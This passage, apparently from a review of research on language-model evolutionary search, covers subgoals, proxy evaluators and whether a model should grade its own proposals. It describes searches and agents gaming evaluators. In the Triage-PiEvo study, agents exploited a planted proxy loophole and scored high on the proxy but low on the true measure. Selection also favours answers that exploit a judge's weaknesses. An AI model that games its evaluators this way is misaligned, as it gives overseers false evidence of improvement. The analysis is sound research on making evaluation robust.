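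A model can also write subgoals while the search is running. In *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search* (2026), the generating model splits a task into subgoals and keeps splitting those that no candidate fully meets. The check on each subgoal is an exact rule, a test run, a measure of text similarity or a model judge, depending on the task.

The subgoals also help the search choose which candidates to combine. Suppose a task has three subgoals. Candidates A and C each meet the first two, and candidate B meets only the third. A and C have the highest individual scores, but both miss the third subgoal. The search scores a pair by taking the higher of the two candidates' scores on each subgoal, so A and B get full marks and are a more promising pair than A and C.

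As with a checklist, the model may leave a necessary step out of its subgoals. An external check of the complete task will reveal the omission, but if a model judge checks everything, it may go unnoticed. *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search* reports better average and best results than open-source search systems on three sets of open problems. Those results come from the whole method, including its new ways of combining candidates, so they can't be credited to the subgoals alone.

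*Janus* (2026) describes a search that evolves programs together with *proxy evaluators*, which are lightweight programs that predict the result of a resource-intensive test. The system uses the proxies to choose which programs to test and corrects the proxies with the real results. In five domains, it needed 59.1% fewer real tests to match the final improvement of a search that evolved only the programs.

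This design needs the real tests because a search can exploit a proxy, as it can any other evaluator. *Triage-PiEvo* (2026) planted a loophole in a proxy for a scientific search. Agents without a safeguard accepted misleading results between five and six times per run on average, and their candidates scored above 0.90 on the proxy but below 0.40 on the true measure. Because the loophole was planted, these figures show how large the gap can become but can't be used to estimate how often it occurs.

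### Should a model grade its own proposals?

Google's developers have a rule that, in such systems, whatever proposes a change must not grade it. Melnyk and Dai (2026), in *Driving the Agent Quality Flywheel from Your Coding Agent*, apply this rule to a tool for improving AI agents, in which a coding agent proposes fixes and a separate evaluation service scores the results. They argue that an optimiser that grades itself learns to game the metric instead of improving the agent. They also acknowledge that the service's graders are models and that their scores are not ground truth.

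Some separation is well supported. In Pan and colleagues' essay experiment, grading in a fresh conversation kept the model's grades close to the human ones. Separation also makes scores comparable. In *Adaptive Proxy Evaluation for Autonomously Improving ML Agents*, Baskaran, Hebbar and colleagues point out that nobody can trust a comparison between candidate programs if each one defines its own test, and they propose one external layer that evaluates all of them.

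But a search can succeed without following the rule. Karlekar and colleagues got large gains on mathematics problems with a single small model that both wrote and compared the answers. Following the rule also doesn't guarantee success. In Gozel's experiment, the writer and the judge were different models but shared a mistake. Melnyk and Dai's reason for the rule also applies more widely than the rule itself. In most evolutionary searches the model doesn't learn anything, but selection alone still favors answers that exploit the weaknesses of whichever judge supplies the score.

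Their example also shows how hard it is to separate the roles completely. A developer worried that a travel-planning agent ignored changes that users made partway through a conversation. The coding agent designed a new measure of this problem, had the service grade 25 simulated conversations, and proposed a fix. The share of ignored changes fell from 21% to 5%, but the 21% was only four conversations, so the improvement amounts to about three. The coding agent didn't grade its own fix, but it wrote the grading criterion, which a person approved.

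Melnyk and Dai advise users to trust the difference in score between two runs more than either score alone. This works if the judge overrates both versions by the same amount, because the error cancels. But repeated selection favors changes that make a version more appealing to the judge, and those changes can inflate the difference too.

Although GPT-5.2 wrote both the evaluators and the programs they scored in MEMENTO, each evaluator was ordinary code that the system finalized before the search for programs began. No program could therefore raise its score through persuasion or cause the criteria to change. But any mistakes in a fixed evaluator also remain throughout the search. *Janus* can correct its proxies because real tests supply information that the model didn't write, as human ratings would for an essay.
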